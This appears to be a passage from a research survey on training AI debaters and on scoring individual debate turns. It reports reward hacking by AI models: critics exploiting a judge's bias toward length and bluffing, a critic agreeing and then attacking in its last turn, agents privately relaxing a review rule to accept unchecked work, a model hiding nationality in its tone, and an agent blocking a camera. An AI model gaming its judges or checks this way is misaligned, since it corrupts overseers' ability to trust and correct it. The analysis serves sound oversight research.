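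The AB result depended on keeping critiques short. In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report in their summary that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The limit applied only to the visible critique, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. But some subtle errors may take more than 150 words to explain to a weak judge.

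Even with a limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Kenton and colleagues tolerate some of this because they plan to keep only the proposer's first turn at deployment. On this view, a critic may lie as long as its attacks lead to better solutions. A designer who scores the critic's turns for honesty therefore needs a separate reason to do so, such as wanting to use the critic after training or expecting honest critiques to train a better proposer.

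A rebuttal helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. ABA kept the judge reliable for longest, followed by AB and then A, and the proposer's accuracy ranked in the same order. The weakened judge with a rebuttal led to almost the same accuracy as the normal judge without one.

The extra turn improved the verdicts, but the rebuttals weren't models of good argument, since the proposer also turned to capital letters and accusations against the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 study of debates without training, found that removing rebuttals left the judge's scores essentially unchanged. The study doesn't rule out a benefit during training, and the ABA result suggests that there is one when the judge is weak enough.

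Kenton and colleagues also tried to help the judge without a critic by telling the proposer to write its solution as short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in A and then fell faster. They suspect the format took the model's attention away from the mathematics. The instruction changed only how the solution was presented. The judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution and no step had its own reward, so the result is not evidence against process supervision.

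### A critic that agrees and then attacks

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a smaller experiment from 2026, in which the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B played both proposer and critic. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, and the main judge was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The critic spoke once in the two-turn version, while the four-turn version added a reply from the proposer and a final turn for the critic.

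With the Llama judge, both versions of debate led to higher proposer accuracy than training on the judge alone, but lower than training on the answer key. When Qwen was also the judge, the training methods gave similar results, probably because that judge was nearly perfect from the start.

The judge became less accurate as the proposer improved. In the four-turn version with the Llama judge, the share of correct decisions fell sharply after the first 50 updates, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whether or not it had found a mistake. It also learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

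A proposer can improve even when the judge rejects most of its right solutions. Training compares solutions with each other, so the judge only has to accept right ones more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, right solutions still get more reward on average. The smaller this gap is, the more debates the proposer needs to learn from it.

These results come from a single random seed. The team also worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic, and it didn't test an untrained critic. A run of 100 updates, with 512 debates per update, cost about $250, so four set-ups with three seeds each would cost about $3,000.

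The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether debate training protects the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems, so it had less mathematics left to learn. Length may also matter, since the Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, or roughly 575 words, nearly four times the longest critique allowed in the Gemini experiment. The team behind the Qwen experiment blames the rules, under which the critic gains nothing from honesty and always speaks last. It suggests having both debaters write their final statements at the same time, or penalising spurious critiques.

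Other researchers have also found that debaters exploit the judge. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents in prover–estimator games, a related form of debate. The agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that learners don't reliably find the equilibria that a game's incentives favour. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls debate a promising way to train models but lists judge exploitation as an unsolved problem.

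### Does the critic need training?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment simulated debate training without updating any model. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a judge scored the debates. The group simulated a better-trained proposer by picking the highest-scoring of several solutions, and a better-trained critic by picking the critique that most lowered the solution's score.

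The invented example below has two solutions with two critiques each. Each number is the judge's estimate of the chance that the solution is right.

| | Wrong solution | Right solution |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| After critique 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| After critique 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Average critique | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Strongest critique | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Without a critic, the proposer would choose the wrong solution. An average critique is enough to put the right one ahead, and choosing the strongest critique doesn't change the order.

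On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. A rebuttal helped further on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Selecting stronger critiques or rebuttals made almost no difference overall. The main test covered only 28 questions, and estimates for the strongest critics were noisy, so a small benefit may have gone unnoticed.

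Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that training against a fixed critic worked no better than training without one, and concluded that the two debaters have to learn together. This may be because a proposer in training can learn what a fixed critic misses and use it on every question. Picking from an unchanged model's samples wouldn't reveal this.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, saw something similar when they trained models on simple two-player games. A model trained against a fixed opponent rose from winning no games to winning 62.5% of them, but its gains levelled off once it had found strategies that beat that opponent. When a model played against itself, its win rate stayed near 50% because its opponent improved too.

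In the Gemini experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on its own, using the answer key. It learned well when rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, but slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This suggests that the critic's ability wasn't the main obstacle. The judge may have been too noisy or too hard to persuade. In either case, a critic can make a correct point and get little reward for it.

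A verdict can also reward a bad argument for a true conclusion. In one of Arcadia Alignment's examples, a program must calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a star-shaped graph, but its formula is wrong. Two critiques test the formula on a star with two arms of length one, where it gives 6.

The first critique also gives 6 and reports no error there. The second gives 4 and calls the case a counterexample. The judge's estimated probability that the program was correct was 0.59 after the first critique and 0 after the second. The true value is 5, because the first step reaches one end and crossing to the other takes four more steps on average. The winning critic was therefore right that the formula fails on this case but gave the wrong value. This is the debate equivalent of a trace error, and the verdict rewards the whole turn, including the wrong value.

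### How one verdict reaches several turns

The simplest approach gives all of a debater's turns the same reward. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the direct extension of GRPO to games with several turns. This method compares a player's total reward with the group's average and applies the difference to everything that player wrote.

If the group includes both debaters, the comparison is unfair to one of them. A proposer's and a critic's rewards add up to 1, so their joint average is always 0.50. Suppose critics win 70% of the votes on average, and one critic wins 60%. That critic gets +0.10 against the joint average, so training reinforces a below-average performance, whereas it would get −0.10 against the critics' average.

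*SPIRAL* therefore keeps a running average for each role in each game. Without these separate averages, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose from 40% to 47%. The Qwen debate experiment also compared proposers only with proposers and critics only with critics.

*MARSHAL* goes further and gives each turn the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards. This helps in games that give rewards during play. But in a debate where the only reward is the verdict, the sum is the same at every turn, so the method doesn't distinguish a debater's good turns from its bad ones.

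Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, show what this shared number contains. They study agents that use tools, but the same formula applies to a debate. For a turn a in situation s,

R − μ = [V(s) − μ] + [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + [R − Q(s, a)],

where R is the final reward and μ is its average. The first bracket reflects what happened before the turn, the second is the advantage of the turn itself, and the third reflects what happened afterwards. The table applies this to the earlier debate about divisibility by 24, using the same invented values. The average reward is 0.45 for the proposer and 0.55 for the critic.

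| Turn | Reward minus average | Due to earlier turns | Due to this turn | Due to later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposer multiplies 4 by 6 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| 2. Critic objects and asks for a number | +0.40 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| 3. Proposer names 24 | −0.40 | −0.25 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| 4. Critic names 12 | +0.40 | +0.15 | +0.25 | 0 |

The shared number even has the wrong sign for the third turn, because the proposer was already losing and naming 24 slightly improved its chances. Over enough debates, the effects of earlier and later turns average out, so training with the shared number will reinforce this bluff too.

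### Forking a debate at one turn

A designer can remove the effect of earlier turns by comparing different replies to the same transcript. Arnesen and colleagues did a version of this in 2024. Each time the chosen debater spoke, they sampled two speeches and continued the debate from both. With two speeches per debater, this produced four endings. They scored each speech by the judge's average final confidence over all endings that included it.

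Suppose the four endings give the chosen debater 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30, and the first two share an opening speech. That opening scores 0.70 and the alternative scores 0.40. Training then used the difference to set how strongly the model should prefer the better speech:

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−7 × (0.70 − 0.40)]) ≈ 0.89.

These are turn scores, even though the judge never rated a speech by itself. Using the judge's exact confidence also worked better than recording only which speech won, probably because a narrow win then has a different effect from a decisive one.

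Kenton and colleagues fork each debate at one random turn and train only on the different versions of that turn. In ABA, the turn is equally likely to be the solution, the critique or the rebuttal.

With K versions, let Rⱼ be the reward that follows version j. The estimates are

- value of the turn: Q(s, aⱼ) ≈ Rⱼ
- value before the turn: V(s) ≈ (R₁ + … + R_K) / K
- advantage: Rⱼ − (R₁ + … + R_K) / K

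Forking therefore estimates a turn's value from rollouts, much as *Math-Shepherd* labels steps, but with a judge in place of the answer key and the model continuing for both debaters. Kenton and colleagues use a proprietary training algorithm, but a GRPO-style comparison of the versions would calculate the advantage this way, apart from any rescaling.

In three versions of its first turn in the debate about 24, the critic might ask for a number in one, state only the rule about common factors in another, and complain about the proposer's style in the third. If the rewards that follow are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, the average is 0.65 and the advantages (each reward minus the average) are +0.30, −0.05 and −0.25. The request for a number gets credit even though the judge ignored it at the time.

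Like other value estimates, forking rewards a bluff that helps a debater win, and its scores depend on who continues the debate. If the critic rarely thinks of 12, asking for a number scores lower than it would with a stronger critic.

It also doesn't remove the effect of later events, since a good turn may be followed by a bad one. Li and colleagues propose training the last turn first and working backwards, so that each earlier turn is followed by better play. In a four-turn debate, the critic would learn its final speech before the proposer learned its rebuttal.

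### What forking costs and how noisy it is

Forking saves some writing because all versions share the same opening. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that a branch from a random turn requires, on average, about half as much generation as a complete attempt. The saving is smaller in a short debate. With four turns and eight versions of a random turn, the model writes an average of 21.5 turns, compared with 32 for eight separate debates. However, it learns from only eight of those turns, whereas it would learn from all 32 in the separate debates.

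Scoring every turn of an existing debate costs much more. The table assumes four turns and eight rollouts from each point.

| Rollouts start after | Turns left to write | Extra turns | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 3 | 24 | 8 |
| Turn 2 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| Turn 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Turn 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | | 48 | 32 |

Labeling the original four-turn debate takes 48 extra turns, twelve times its own length. In general, running k rollouts after each turn of an n-turn debate takes k × n(n − 1)/2 extra turns and kn verdicts. Doubling the debate to eight turns would raise the number of extra turns to 224.

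In the Qwen experiment, reading and writing text accounted for about $1.20 of each update's $2.50 cost. Twelve times as much text would add about $14 per update, or $1,400 to a $250 run. Exploring many possible replies costs far more. Arcadia Alignment's full tree needed about 52,500 debater responses per question, which cost roughly $500.

Eight rollouts still give only a rough score. If each verdict is a win or a loss and the true chance of winning is p, the standard error is

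√[p(1 − p)/8],

which is 0.18 at even odds. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25. In the debate about 24, the turns changed the speaker's chances by between 0.05 and 0.25, so most of these effects would disappear in the noise. Measuring a difference with a standard error of 0.05 would take 200 verdicts on each side.

Kenton and colleagues take eight votes on each debate, which reduces the noise from the judge but not from how the debate happened to continue. Reducing the second kind of noise requires multiple rollouts from the same turn. If a turn leads to a unanimous win half the time and a unanimous loss half the time, extra votes don't reduce the noise, and the reward from one rollout has a standard error of 0.50. If all rollouts are equally convincing and each vote is a coin flip, eight votes reduce the standard error to 0.18.

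Training can tolerate this much noise because each update averages over hundreds of debates, and a run may include tens of thousands. A designer evaluating a single turn doesn't have that advantage. More rollouts also can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. If the judge always dismisses the point about common factors, 200 verdicts will only give a more precise estimate of how little that point helps a critic win.

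## How can a single debate turn be scored?

Forking a debate takes many rollouts and rewards a bluff whenever it works. Some other methods need less compute, and some measure something other than the turn's effect on the verdict. Most of them come from outside debate training, so predicting how they would behave there involves some guesswork.

### Choosing the most persuasive version

The simplest turn score is a prediction of how persuasive the judge will find the turn. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used such a score to pick arguments. As in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the debaters defended assigned answers about short stories that the judge couldn't read. For each speech in the three rounds, the strongest debaters wrote 16 versions, and a preference model (GPT-4-Turbo with a suitable prompt) selected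 the one it rated most likely to persuade the judge. Like the judge, the model had no access to the story, and it had no answer key.

After these debates, a GPT-4-Turbo judge chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% when it saw only the question and the two answers. It was right 54% of the time after consultancies, in which a single model argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help.

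Selecting for persuasiveness had opposite effects in the two formats. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. To see why, Khan and colleagues gave each debater two chess-style Elo ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong answers. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the predicted chance that the right answer wins is

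1 / (1 + 10^[(E_wrong − E_right)/400]).

A 100-point advantage gives the right side an expected win rate of 64%, and a 200-point advantage gives it 76%. The right side's advantage was larger when the debaters were more persuasive. Among consultants, selection helped the wrong side more than the right side, perhaps because models already defend right answers well and have more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

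The debaters could also quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. Without quotations, the judge was less accurate, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Many debates have no equivalent of a verified quotation.

A persuasiveness score also reflects the judge's biases. Debaters earned higher ratings when told to write 200 or 300 words instead of 100, so Khan and colleagues rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. The judge sometimes changed its decision when the two answers switched order, occasionally while remaining over 98% confident.

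These debaters were not trained on the score, and picking one of 16 samples puts far less pressure on a judge than thousands of training updates would. Kenton and colleagues, who did train debaters, now expect that debaters will learn to hack the judge during training unless the rules restrict them.

### Measuring how far the judge moves

Instead of guessing what will persuade the judge, a designer can ask the judge what they believe. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did this with human debaters, most of them from a university debate team. The judge gave a probability for each answer at the start and after every round, then decided whether to continue. The final scores were

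- judge: log₂(probability of the right answer) − 0.05t
- debater: log₂(probability of the debater's own answer),

where t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm gives judges a reason to report their true beliefs. Moving from 50% to certainty in the right answer is worth one bit, and another round is worth its cost only if the judge expects to gain more than 0.05 bits.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Each round moved them towards the right answer by an average of 0.09 bits in debates and 0.01 bits in consultancies. A gain of 0.09 bits raises a judge's probability for the right answer from 50% to only about 53%. Some rounds moved judges further, in either direction, but many individual turns probably have effects too small to detect from one person's reported probabilities.

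Michael and colleagues scored debaters only at the end. A designer could instead score each round by the change in log₂(probability). These changes would add up to the final score minus the starting score, just as plain changes in belief do.

However, with logarithms, the debate is no longer zero-sum. When the judge moves from 50% to 90%, one debater gains 0.85 bits and the other loses 2.32. Suppose a debater can either leave the judge at 50% or make an argument equally likely to move the judge to 90% or 10%. The first option scores −1, while the second averages −1.74. A debater trained on this score might learn to keep the judge confused, so plain changes in probability seem safer as a training reward.

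In these debates, the judge saw both speeches in a round before reporting a single probability, so the change in probability reflects the combined effect of both speeches. To score each speech separately, the judge would also have to report a probability between them.

Michael and colleagues reviewed the roughly two dozen human debates in which the judge was wrong. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. A score based on the judge's belief would be as low for that argument as for a worthless one. In 8%, the judge switched sides and ended the debate before the other debater could reply. The speech that caused the switch would get an undeserved high score.

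### Checking whether an objection is real

A score can also leave persuasion aside and ask whether the turn is valid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes how DeepSeek did this for a model that criticises mathematical proofs. This verifier lists a proof's flaws and then grades it 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally wrong). DeepSeek first rewarded it for matching the grade given by experts:

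grade reward = 1 − |verifier's grade − experts' grade|.

This leaves a loophole, because a verifier that invents a flaw in a bad proof still earns the full reward if its grade is right. The critic in the star-graph debate similarly won with a wrong value as its evidence.

To close the loophole, DeepSeek asked experts to rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It checks whether each reported flaw exists and whether the flaws justify the grade. The verifier's reward became

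format × grade reward × quality of the analysis.

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct grade can't make up for an invented flaw. If the proof deserves 0.5 and the verifier gives it 0.5 because of an invented flaw, the grade reward is 1, the quality score is 0 and the total is 0.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. So the check changed something that a reward for correct grades would not have measured. But the meta-verifier measured this improvement, and the verifier had trained on the meta-verifier's scores, so some of the gain could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

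DeepSeek argues that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and debate rests on a similar hope. It later graded new proofs automatically by analyzing each proof many times and repeatedly checking each reported flaw. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If no flaw was confirmed, the proof received a 1. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure entirely replaced human grading in the last two rounds of training.

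A similar check could discourage a critic from condemning every solution, as the Qwen critic learned to do. The researchers suggested penalising spurious critiques, and one way would be to multiply the critic's share of the votes by a validity score. A critic that won 75% of the votes with an invented flaw would score 0.75 × 0 = 0, while one that won only 25% with a real flaw would score 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

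This penalty wouldn't fix the proposer's reward. If a false objection persuades the judge to reject a correct solution, the proposer still gets only 0.25, and training discourages the correct solution. Since the main aim is usually to improve the proposer, the designer should also restore the votes the proposer lost to the false objection, perhaps by judging the solution again without it.

The checker also has to understand the argument. A checker that knows the theorem would credit the critic's point about common factors, which the judge dismissed. If the same weak judge does the checking, it will probably dismiss the point again. *ScalePRM* (2025) warns that a verifier can give a step the right label for the wrong reason, and it prompts the checker to think about how it would verify each step itself. This prompt may make the checker less likely to merely accept what it reads, but it can't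 supply knowledge the checker lacks. To find out how often a checker fails, a designer needs solutions in which experts have located and confirmed the errors, the kind of data that *FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls for.

Validity alone is also a poor goal for a critic, because one that loses reward for false objections and gains nothing for real ones does best by saying nothing. DeepSeek avoids this problem because its verifier gives the wrong grade if it overlooks a serious flaw. In a debate without an answer key, the critic's only reason to object is the chance to win the verdict.

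DeepSeek also found a way to reward a model for admitting its own mistakes, which a verdict rarely does. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, the proof-writing model tended to call its proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore trained it on

0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment,

where the quality depends on both the accuracy of the predicted grade and the validity of the reasons. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model admits the flaws and explains them properly, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A proposer could get similar credit for conceding a valid objection, as long as the credit stays too small to make writing bad solutions worthwhile.

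### Crediting a turn with what it controls

The verdict on a whole debate depends on many turns, but a single turn may have a narrower result that is easier to check. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, November 2026) uses this idea to train two agents that review each other's work over several episodes. Each agent solves a task, exchanges short messages with the other, and accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. In the main test, the log is too long to send, so the agent should always reject.

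The feedback during the game rewards agents for breaking the rule. Each agent earns 10 points if its decision matches whether the other's work was actually correct, and the work is correct about 87% of the time. Accepting without checking therefore earns an average of 8.7 points, while following the rule earns 1.3. Agents soon write themselves private notes that relax the rule, and then accept each other's work without checking it.

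Luo and colleagues left that feedback in place but trained the agents on a different reward for each turn.

| Turn | Reward used in training |
|---|---|
| Decision, with the complete log | +1 if right, −1 if wrong |
| Decision, without the complete log | 0 for rejecting, −1 for accepting |
| Message | Average reward of the two agents' decisions |
| Private note after an episode | Reward of the agent's next decision |
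| Work on the agent's own task | +1 if its answer is right, −1 if not |

They compared each turn with the same turn in other attempts, so a proper rejection earned credit even in an attempt that otherwise went badly. Both agents accepted without the log in 65% of episodes before training and 1% afterwards. Their success on their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%.

Giving the task-solving turns their own reward seems to have helped. After four updates, agents trained without it still approved each other's work improperly in 25.0% of episodes, compared with 8.3% for the full method, and solved 80.8% of their own tasks, compared with 86.7%. But Luo and colleagues didn't test the evidence-based reward as a single sum for the whole attempt, so most of the improvement could come from rewarding evidence instead of outcomes, and little from assigning credit turn by turn.

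In a debate, a program could check whether a quotation appears in the solution and penalise the turn that contains an invented one. A rule for the critic's request in the debate about 24 would be harder to write. A designer might give credit for a question if the answer contains something the judge can check, but the critic could then earn credit just by asking the proposer to confirm that 4 is even. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess, and much of what happens in a debate requires that kind of judgement.

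Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, credit messages according to whether they help the reader. Their "multi-agent debate" is cooperative: three different models answer the same question over three rounds and can read each other's earlier responses. A small separate model decides which responses each of them sees, and it is the only model that training changes. Its reward depends on the reader's answer before and after each choice:

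- wrong to right: +2a
- right to wrong: −2a
- still wrong: −a/2 with three agents
- still right: +a in the main experiment,

where a is 1 in the first round of choices and 1.5 in the second. Two choices that leave the answer wrong, followed by one that corrects it, earn −a/2 − a/2 + 2a = a. The reward therefore encourages the model to keep trying.

On 100 hard mathematics problems, this reward led to 65.2% accuracy. Using the same a in every round gave 64.7%, and using only +1 and −1 gave 64.3%. With a standard deviation of about three points, these differences could easily be due to chance. Ye and colleagues didn't compare their rewards with one given only for the final answer.

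The debate version would reward any turn that moves the judge from the wrong answer to the right one. Unlike a belief score, it would never reward successful deception. But it needs an answer key, and it would weaken the contest, because a debater assigned the wrong answer could earn the reward by arguing badly on purpose.

### Approving a turn without waiting for the result

Some forms of cheating take several turns to work, such as the Qwen critic's habit of agreeing first and attacking in its last turn. If training passes the final reward back to the first turn, it reinforces the false agreement that made the surprise attack possible.

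Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this link. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise its immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) maximises only

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer understands well enough to approve.

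Uesato and colleagues made a similar argument in 2022. An assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction could earn more reward by changing what they want. If users rate each action separately, changing their later preferences doesn't raise the reward of the action that changed them. The assistant might still influence its users, but training wouldn't reinforce it for doing so. The alternative, penalising each kind of tampering once someone notices it, may fix the obvious cases but miss the subtle ones.

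Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in three settings, giving both methods the same step rewards. In the first, a model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write simple tests that bad programs could pass. The MONA model earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

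In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. The training data were biased so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision. The ordinarily trained model never mentioned nationality, but it learned to encode it in its tone. It described the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, then used that difference to decide on the loan. The MONA model didn't learn to do this. The third setting was a simple grid world, where an ordinarily trained agent blocked a camera to collect a reward twice, while the MONA agent did the task as intended.

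In the experiment most relevant to debate, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as approval, instead of asking an overseer to assess the rewritten loan application. The hidden code came back because the rewriting model learned to influence the fixed copy. Forking a debate also scores a turn by letting models continue from it, so it may reward the set-ups that MONA is designed to prevent, even if the continuing models don't change during training.

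Under MONA, the Qwen critic's first turn would earn no reward from the surprise attack in its last turn. But the last turn could still mislead the judge on its own. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and they warn that such cheating is more likely if an agent can explain why its action is good before the overseer scores it. A debate turn consists almost entirely of that kind of explanation.

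A deeper problem is that MONA works against the purpose of debate. The threat of later exposure deters lying only if training penalizes the lie once it is exposed. In the debate about 24, MONA doesn't penalize the proposer's false opening when the critic names 12 unless the overseer anticipated the mistake, and an overseer who can reliably do that has little need for the debate.

However, approval can take a lot of work to produce. Farquhar and colleagues suggest it could come from a prediction market or even a whole research project. An overseer could perhaps commission a separate critique of each turn before scoring it, without looking at how the actual debate continued. This would restore some of the threat of exposure, but it would require a small extra debate for every turn.

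MONA also gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and that an overseer would probably have rejected. An overseer could reject the critic's request for a number in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider closer monitoring a better first step.

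### Which turns are worth scoring?

A designer may not need to score every turn. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran debates, with no training, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They measured the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions.

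Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five model pairs, compared with letting the judge hear only the proposer. The judges in those pairs accepted wrong solutions less often, which matters because training would reward every wrong solution the judge accepts. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening. Removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged, so a score based on the judge's reaction to them would have measured mostly noise.

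For the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and debate didn't help. The judges in these pairs also did less checking of their own when there was a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts by one of these judges, the share that included independent checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. A turn score from such a judge would largely reflect whether it had accepted the critic's claims.

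Rebuttals may matter more in other debates. The critic here was free to agree, so the proposer didn't always face an attack. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped in training when they weakened the judge. In the human debates, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round. Elasky and colleagues point out that rebuttals could be useful in training even if they don't change verdicts.

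Still, the opening critique looks like the best place to start. If the debate ends there, each debater has only one turn, so the verdict already scores individual turns. But a single critique may mix real flaws with invented ones. A validity check could separate them, whereas a belief score would give the whole critique one number.

None of the experiments above tests whether scoring turns makes debaters more accurate or more honest, because none compares opposed debaters trained with turn scores against the same debaters trained only on the verdict. *MONA* comes closest to isolating the effect of how reward reaches each step, but it studies one agent at a time, mostly in tasks with two steps. *PROVE* trains several kinds of turn in agents that are supposed to check each other, but has no version that shares one reward across them.

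## How does a debate turn differ from a reasoning step?

Without an experiment that isolates the effect of turn scores, the case for them rests largely on an analogy between a debate turn and a solution step. The same formulas apply to both, but the analogy is weaker on what the reward means, who else is acting and how much a single action contains.

### A verdict in place of an answer

In mathematics, a program compares the rollout's final answer with a known one, but a debate rollout ends in a judge's opinion. This difference matters because, as Uesato and colleagues warn, process and outcome feedback probably agree more closely in mathematics than in fields where manipulating people can improve the measured result.

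This matters for rollout labels, as an example with invented numbers shows. If half of a solver's steps are sound, and a sound step leads to a right answer 80% of the time and an unsound one 5% of the time, then 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05) = 94% of the steps that lead to a right answer are sound. If half of a debater's claims are true, and it wins 60% of the time after a true claim and 40% of the time after a false one, then only 60% of the claims followed by a win are true.

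A judge's mistakes may also repeat from one question to the next. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the gap between training and held-out rewards grew greatly for the model trained on the answer key, but only slightly for the one trained on a judge's verdicts. They conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics does, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question. A trick that sways the judge may work on thousands of questions, whereas a wrong step that happens to give the right answer in one problem usually won't in the next.

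The difference is still one of degree. ProcessBench showed that right answers also become worse evidence of sound reasoning as problems get harder. And a verdict can be a fairly good guide, as it was when Kenton and colleagues added a critic with a word limit. But their judge ruled on problems with definite answers, and they warn that without such answers a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones. Elasky and colleagues, who worked with code and logic puzzles, likewise don't take their results as evidence about fuzzier subjects.

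If verdicts encourage good arguments less than right answers encourage good reasoning, turn-level feedback has more to correct. But the easiest ways to produce that feedback would copy the judge's mistakes. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers agreed well with human step labels, but a model trained on verdicts would probably learn to recognise persuasive turns.

### An opponent who changes during training

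Whether a calculation is correct doesn't change during training, but a debate turn's chance of winning depends on an opponent who is also learning. In the debate about divisibility by 24, suppose the proposer's false proof gets 90% of the votes if the critic fails to name 12, and 5% if the critic names it. While the critic names 12 in 30% of debates, the proof's expected share of the votes is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645. Once the critic names it in 90% of debates, that share falls to 0.135. A turn scorer trained on the early debates would still score the proof at about 0.65, and so would keep rewarding the proposer for a proof that now wins few votes.

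The value of a partial mathematical solution also changes during training, because the solver changes. It mostly rises, since a better solver succeeds more often from almost any correct beginning. But the value of a debate turn can both rise and fall as each side adapts to the other. A steady win rate can hide these changes, as in the self-play games of *SPIRAL*.

Kenton and colleagues looked for such changes by pairing each debater with versions of its opponent from slightly earlier and later in training, 5% of the run apart. The proposer improved against a fixed critic for about the first 40% of training, and the critic improved against a fixed proposer for about the first 25%. After those periods, they found no consistent trend or clear cycles. A turn scorer might therefore need frequent retraining early on and less later, although comparing only neighbouring versions could miss a slow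 change. Forking a debate avoids outdated scores because the current models write the continuations, but it needs new rollouts every time.

### A refutation that nobody finds

Even fresh rollouts mislead if the current critic doesn't know how to refute a false claim. Suppose only one refutation would convince the judge, and the critic writes it once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that eight rollouts all miss it is

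0.999⁸ ≈ 99.2%,

so the false claim nearly always gets a perfect score. Against this critic, the claim really does win 99.9% of the time, so the rollouts are measuring its value correctly. With 1,000 rollouts, there would be a 63% chance of seeing the refutation at least once, but the average score would still be about 0.999.

In mathematics, a weak completer usually causes a correct step to get a low label. In a debate, a weak critic causes the opposite error, a high label for a false claim, which is more dangerous because training then reinforces the claim.

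One remedy would be to count a claim as refuted if the critic wins any of the rollouts. This reverses the hard label from *Math-Shepherd* and has a matching weakness. If the critic occasionally persuades the judge to reject a true claim, almost every true claim would count as refuted given enough rollouts. The rule would work only if something else checked the refutations.

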